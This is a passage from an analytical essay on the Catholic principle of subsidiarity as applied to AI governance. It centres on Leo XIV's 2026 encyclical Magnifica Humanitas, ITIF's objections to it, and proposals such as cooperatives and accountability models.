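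The test depends heavily on what "responsibly" means. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a higher authority that is more capable than any lower one at almost every task of government. Lower bodies then always look inadequate, so a rule that moves authority upward whenever a lower body is shown to be incapable keeps moving it. CAPP-USA's test avoids this problem if "responsibly" means well enough, but not if it means as well as the higher body could. Pius XI's rule supports the first reading, while CAPP-USA leans towards the second when it writes of distributing responsibility "according to competence".

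Some of the test's assignments are also doubtful. Suppose a program that flags essays as machine-written wrongly accuses 2% of native speakers and 6% of other pupils. A school with fifty pupils in each group would expect one false accusation in the first and three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. A ministry with fifty thousand in each would expect 1,000 and 3,000, and would almost certainly notice the pattern. The school is better placed to find out that a particular girl wrote her own essay, but it has too few cases to detect the bias reliably. Both levels therefore have to take part, but the test assigns the task to only one.

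Switzerland, CAPP-USA's example of subsidiarity in practice, offers only modest support. CAPP-USA reports that the cantons share ethical audits before they seek federal help, and that the country ranks high for AI readiness. CAPP-USA also acknowledges that local AI labs remain underfunded compared with federal initiatives. A rich country with strong universities might rank high under a centralised system too.

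The most useful and most concrete proposal comes from CAPP-USA, which wants each school, hospital or local government service to assess an AI system's effects on its community before deploying it, rather than leave the assessment to a federal agency or the vendor. Paragraph 110's "institutions" could start on this now. But a small school would still depend on the vendor for most of the technical facts, and the proposal does not require the vendor to provide them. CAPP-USA also has no procedure for settling the dispute if the school and the education ministry reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

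## Magnifica Humanitas (2026): subsidiarity applied to technology companies

In *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), Leo XIV turned to the companies that supply AI. Users such as a small school depend on these companies for most of the facts. He signed the encyclical, his first, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. It ranks above the 2024 peace message and *Antiqua et Nova*, and it covers much more than AI governance, including work, education, slavery and war.

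Leo starts by observing in paragraph 5 that states once guided most innovation, but the main drivers today are private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. This shift in power makes it harder for anyone to direct technology towards the common good.

### Companies as the highest level

Paragraphs 68 to 70 mostly restate the older teaching, including that subsidiarity is no excuse for the state to withdraw. Leo also wants people to take part in decisions, at a level as close to them as possible, rather than learn of them afterwards.

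Paragraph 71 newly applies subsidiarity to technology companies. In the digital world, Leo writes, the highest level "is not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors" with de facto power over everyday life. They set the terms of access, decide what people see, and shape how people interact and earn money. He concludes that companies may not impose these decisions from above, opaquely and unilaterally. He asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, equitable access to data and avenues for recourse.

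Earlier popes had not gone this far. Pius XI attacked private economic dictatorship on grounds of social justice, and the Compendium mentioned monopolies only in passing. Leo's footnotes here cite passages of *Fratelli Tutti* on popular movements and the limits of markets, but neither passage ranks a company above a government.

Suppose a tenants' association with 400 members organises through a social network. The network changes how it ranks posts, and the association's notices now reach 40 members instead of 300. The tenants can no longer do something they used to do well, they cannot find out why, and they have nobody to ask. One could reasonably call this a failure of subsidiarity, even though nobody banned the association and no public authority took part.

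The claim that the state is not the highest level needs qualifying, though, because a government can fine a company, tax it, break it up or ban its product. Leo is describing practical power, and he compares companies with many governments, not all. His description fits a small country facing a foreign platform much better than it fits the United States or China.

Treating companies as the higher level also carries a risk, because in Catholic teaching a higher authority may rightly direct and coordinate those below it, and a company might welcome that role. Leo rules out this reading in paragraph 110, where he rejects the assumption that technical power confers "the right to govern". Companies therefore have a higher body's duties to those below them but not its authority. They also remain private associations whose freedom the state should respect. Leo does not specify how large a company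 must be to count as a higher level.

Paragraph 72 makes states and transnational institutions responsible for securing fair rules, so that local communities, schools, religious institutions and associations have a voice in choices about jobs, services and data. Leo's model is Nehemiah, the biblical leader who assigned each family a section of Jerusalem's walls to rebuild and coordinated the work. In the digital case, Leo gives that role to public authorities.

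It is unclear whether governments can be trusted to regulate technology companies. Pius XI described powerful men fighting for control of the state, and Leo warns in paragraph 109 that regulatory influence lies in the hands of a few. If this is true, he is asking governments to restrain the companies that influence them. Independent oversight at several levels helps, since a company then has more people to win over, but it doesn't guarantee that regulators will resist that influence.

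### Values, data and the power to correct

Developers use the word "alignment" for making an AI system act in accordance with human values. In paragraph 198, Leo wants developers to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible. In paragraph 107, he also requires that people be able to debate the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to "shared standards of social justice". He warns that without such a debate, whoever controls AI will decide its morality for everybody. According to InCyber's *Magnifica Humanitas*, alignment in Silicon Valley essentially means keeping a model within the framework its designers set, whereas Leo asks who sets the framework.

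Leo's condition matters little for a rule against helping to build a bomb, which nearly everyone accepts, but it matters a great deal when somebody asks a chatbot about euthanasia. The company has to choose whether the chatbot argues, informs or declines, and that choice affects millions of people. The shared standards would have to come from people who now disagree, and an open debate among them might well end in an answer that Leo rejects, since he lists euthanasia among grave wrongs in paragraph 55.

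In paragraph 67 Leo extends the universal destination of goods to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. In paragraph 108 he argues that many people contribute to data, so its ownership cannot stay solely in private hands, and that societies should find creative ways to manage it as a common or shared good. But in paragraph 178, where he condemns the extraction of health data from vulnerable regions, he wants individuals to regain the power to decide how others use their data. These aims can conflict. For example, if a district's clinics pool their records to study a local disease, the study works best when it includes nearly everyone, but patients with the right to decide how their data is used can refuse to take part. Leo does not propose a way to satisfy both aims.

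His strongest claim about subsidiarity, in paragraph 109, is that communities must keep the ability to make "choices and corrections", and that letting them oversee standards others have already set is not enough. The remedies in paragraph 71 fall short of this. The tenants' association could learn how the network ranks posts, have an auditor check it and lodge a complaint, but someone else would still write the ranking rules.

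Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance* connects Leo's call for participation with older Catholic teaching on democracy. Democracy alone would not much help a group of four hundred tenants who post notices on a platform with a billion users, because a majority of users could impose a ranking rule on them just as a company can. Letting each group decide how to order its own notices would be closer to what Leo wants, since the tenants can run a noticeboard but have little to contribute to a rule for a billion strangers.

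### Markets and international institutions

Leo says societies can no longer rely solely on the "invisible hand" of the market (paragraph 163). He wants justice at every stage of economic activity, not only in redistribution afterwards. When algorithms influence credit, hiring or access to services, people should be able to understand and contest the decisions (paragraph 164). Employers who introduce automation should take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retraining and workers' participation (paragraph 156). Legislators should set age limits online and hold service providers accountable, so that families do not carry the whole burden (paragraph 142). This improves on the vague appeal to regulators in *Antiqua et Nova*.

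*Magnifica Humanitas* sometimes specifies the level at which a problem should be addressed. Automation affects rich and poor regions differently, so paragraph 153 calls for national and local solutions that involve intermediate bodies. Paragraph 163 calls for international cooperation because many economic decisions cross borders.

In paragraph 64 Leo invites people to imagine more effective international institutions that would protect the global common good without compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples. He is more specific in chapter five, where he wants a shared framework to curb the technological arms race (paragraph 200) and negotiated rules on digital technologies in response to cyberattacks and manipulation (paragraph 225). He considers the United Nations essential but in need of profound reform (paragraph 226). None of these passages repeats Francis's call for a treaty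 on AI "in its many forms". Subsidiarity supports Leo's narrower requests more easily than it supports such a treaty, because no state can end an arms race alone.

### ITIF's objection

On 29 May, four days after the encyclical appeared, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) published a reply, *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy*. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument deserves an answer on the merits. The reply praises Leo's moral framework but objects to using it as a case for regulation. It argues that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state, so private ordering, in which companies and customers settle matters among themselves under general law, fits the principle better than regulation does. It adds that AI markets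 are competitive and that new rules, especially international ones, are premature.

ITIF is largely right about the history. Paragraph 80 of *Quadragesimo Anno* is about the state, and so was most later teaching. But Pius XI worded the rule in paragraph 79 more broadly, to cover any "greater and higher association". ITIF also quotes Leo's statement that individuals and families should be free to act, but omits the words that follow, "as far as possible, without harming the common good". In the same paragraph, Leo denies that subsidiarity justifies the state's disengagement.

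*Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, gives a better reason for extending the rule to companies. Digital platforms deal directly with individuals and bypass the families, schools, associations and local media in between. Pius XI complained that individualism had left little between individuals and the state. Leo's application of the rule to companies is new, but Pius's reason for the rule also applies when there is little between individuals and a few platforms.

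ITIF offers weak evidence that earlier popes were comfortable with large firms. It reads *Quadragesimo Anno* as praise for models in which firms enjoy "a certain monopoly privilege", but in paragraph 92, the source of the phrase, the privilege belongs to syndicates, meaning unions and employers' associations. In paragraphs 91 to 95 Pius XI was describing, without naming it, the system Mussolini's government had set up in Italy. Only a syndicate that the state recognised could represent the workers or employers of a trade and conclude labour agreements for them, and the state banned strikes and lockouts. Pius listed some advantages, such as peaceful cooperation between classes, and then reported fears that the state was replacing free activity and serving political ends. None of this concerns the size of firms such as cloud companies. ITIF correctly notes that Pius did not condemn size as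 such, but Leo does not condemn it either.

To support private ordering, ITIF relies on John Paul II, who wrote in paragraph 15 of *Centesimus Annus* that the state should follow subsidiarity by creating favourable conditions for free economic activity. But in the next sentence he also gave the state a direct task under solidarity, which was to defend the weakest and limit the autonomy of those who determine working conditions. So even if subsidiarity favoured private ordering, Catholic teaching would still permit regulation on grounds of solidarity.

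Private ordering also does little for people who are not party to the agreement. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, quotes his admission that every leading AI lab works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. An essay from Duke University applies the point to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and argues that its release should not depend on one company's voluntary decision, however good its intentions. A hospital whose software such a model could break into has no say in that decision and may not even be a customer.

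Leo writes of "new monopolies of AI" without analysing any market, and ITIF's objection to the term is fair. ITIF points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek compete with Google, Meta and Alibaba in models, that at least five companies compete in cloud computing, and that Amazon and AMD are in a position to challenge Nvidia in chips, so "monopoly" is the wrong word for most of these markets. Scale can also lower costs, and firms need to recover what they spend on research.

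But competition mainly protects whoever does the choosing. If five companies sell hiring software, they compete for the employer's business, and the applicant has to accept whichever program the employer buys. The tenants' association can switch to another network, but switching does little good unless most of its members switch too. Leo also regards rivalry as part of the problem. When he calls for "disarming" AI in paragraph 110, he means freeing it from a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, and more competitors would probably speed up that race.

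On timing, ITIF notes that *Rerum Novarum* followed more than a century of industrial development, whereas nobody yet knows how AI will turn out. This is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that will soon be obsolete, and Leo concedes in paragraph 98 that statements about AI date quickly, but it does not justify waiting a century, since workers fared badly during the last such wait. Nashua Telegraph's *The Vatican, AI and the Pacing Problem* (2026) invokes the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, people can change it but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, it is hard to change. The article recommends voluntary industry standards and light federal regulation, including advance notice of the most powerful models so that the government can review them for national security. Because a notice requirement is easy to revise, it meets much of ITIF's concern.

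ITIF applies Leo's phrase about international "regulations and protections" to AI governance in general, but it comes from paragraph 155, which concerns workers. ITIF's objection still applies, because Leo asks for international action on AI elsewhere. ITIF wants clear evidence that lower levels cannot cope before authority is concentrated higher up, which is a proper use of subsidiarity. Supporters of a rule on autonomous weapons can provide that evidence, but Leo provides little of it for international labour rules.

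### From the encyclical to practice

Stanisław Fel and Jarosław Kozak of the Catholic University of Lublin and Marta Choroszewicz of the University of Eastern Finland have turned the encyclical into a governance model, published in *AI and Ethics*. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Researchers develop new model for ethical AI governance*, existing models focus on who should control AI, while this one focuses on which principles should govern the sharing of power, so that someone remains accountable when many institutions are involved. Six of its eight principles are those Leo applies to digital power in paragraph 96: subsidiarity, solidarity, social justice, human dignity, the common good and the universal destination of goods. The other two are shared responsibility, and transparency together with accountability.

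In one example, a program may help assess claims for welfare benefits, but a specific person must remain responsible for the final decision. Applicants receive an explanation they can understand and may challenge the result. Independent auditors examine the system, and representatives of the groups it affects help oversee it.

This is far more definite than the list of actors in *Antiqua et Nova*. Still, an official who signs 60 decisions in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and will probably accept most of what the program recommends. To exercise real judgement, she needs her superiors to give her more time, the program's error rates and permission to disagree. The example also begins after the program has been chosen, so it leaves open whether the town or the national ministry should choose it. Solidarity is a reason to treat people equally across the country, while subsidiarity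 is a reason to let the town decide if it can manage, and the example does not settle which should prevail.

Andrew Mercer, a theologian at a Catholic student centre in Missouri, thinks that users can breach subsidiarity too. In *Subsidiarity*, published in Front Porch Republic, he argues that forming a mind through study, reading and discussion is work for individuals and their communities. In his view, companies breach the principle when they claim that work aggressively and without transparency, as do people who willingly hand it over. He therefore calls subsidiarity an intellectual virtue as well as a principle of social order.

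Pius XI's rule was against taking tasks away from people, but people often hand tasks over willingly without wronging anyone. A shopkeeper who gives her books to an accountant still runs the shop. Mercer is more convincing about tasks that people do in order to learn. A pupil who has a chatbot write his essay misses the practice the teacher meant him to get. Leo similarly wants schools and families to teach people when not to use AI (paragraph 140).

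Walter Scheirer, in National Catholic Reporter, wants alternatives to Silicon Valley, including start-ups such as the Catholic company Longbeard and truly open-source systems that users can inspect and reconfigure. A parent could then switch off a system's ability to do homework or generate sexually suggestive images. Developers could also train systems on public-domain or Creative Commons material instead of monitoring users. Reconfigurable systems would give families some of the choice that Leo asks for in paragraph 109. But a swindler could also strip the safeguards from a voice-cloning model, so the case for openness is much stronger for household settings than for abilities that endanger strangers.

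Ownership is the main concern of Nathan Schneider, in *Pope Leo XIV Compares AI to the Industrial Revolution*. Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, recalls that Leo XIII wanted as many people as possible to become owners, and that *Rerum Novarum* inspired cooperatives such as Spain's Mondragon. He sees the beginnings of something similar in AI:

- The Swiss government and academics produced Apertus, a model with fully documented designs and data sources. Some of its developers founded a cooperative in which users co-own their interface with the model.
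- Land O'Lakes, an American farmers' cooperative, offers AI tools based on data that its members own together.
- European research institutions co-own Transkribus and jointly train its software to transcribe historical texts.

Schneider would also let governments encourage better forms of ownership, or require them in high-risk industries like AI. Cooperatives fit paragraph 109 better than audits do, because their members set the standards themselves. They seem to work best when members already share a task and a body of data, as farmers and archivists do. It is harder to form one around a general-purpose model, and even the Apertus cooperative gives users a share in the interface, not in the model. Cooperatives also don't automatically protect outsiders, since farmers who own their data together could still use it to exploit the labourers they hire.

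Leo also applies subsidiarity to the Church, asking in paragraphs 87 and 89 for genuine participation and regular assessment of how its ministers use their authority. Robert Hurley, a professor of management at Fordham University, argues that the Church is well placed to advise others on governance because its decades-long failure to stop the sexual abuse of children taught it that organisations need outside checks. He thinks Leo understands this. He adds that the Church must share power with priests, women religious and lay members to keep children safe, and that it has not yet fully accepted this need.
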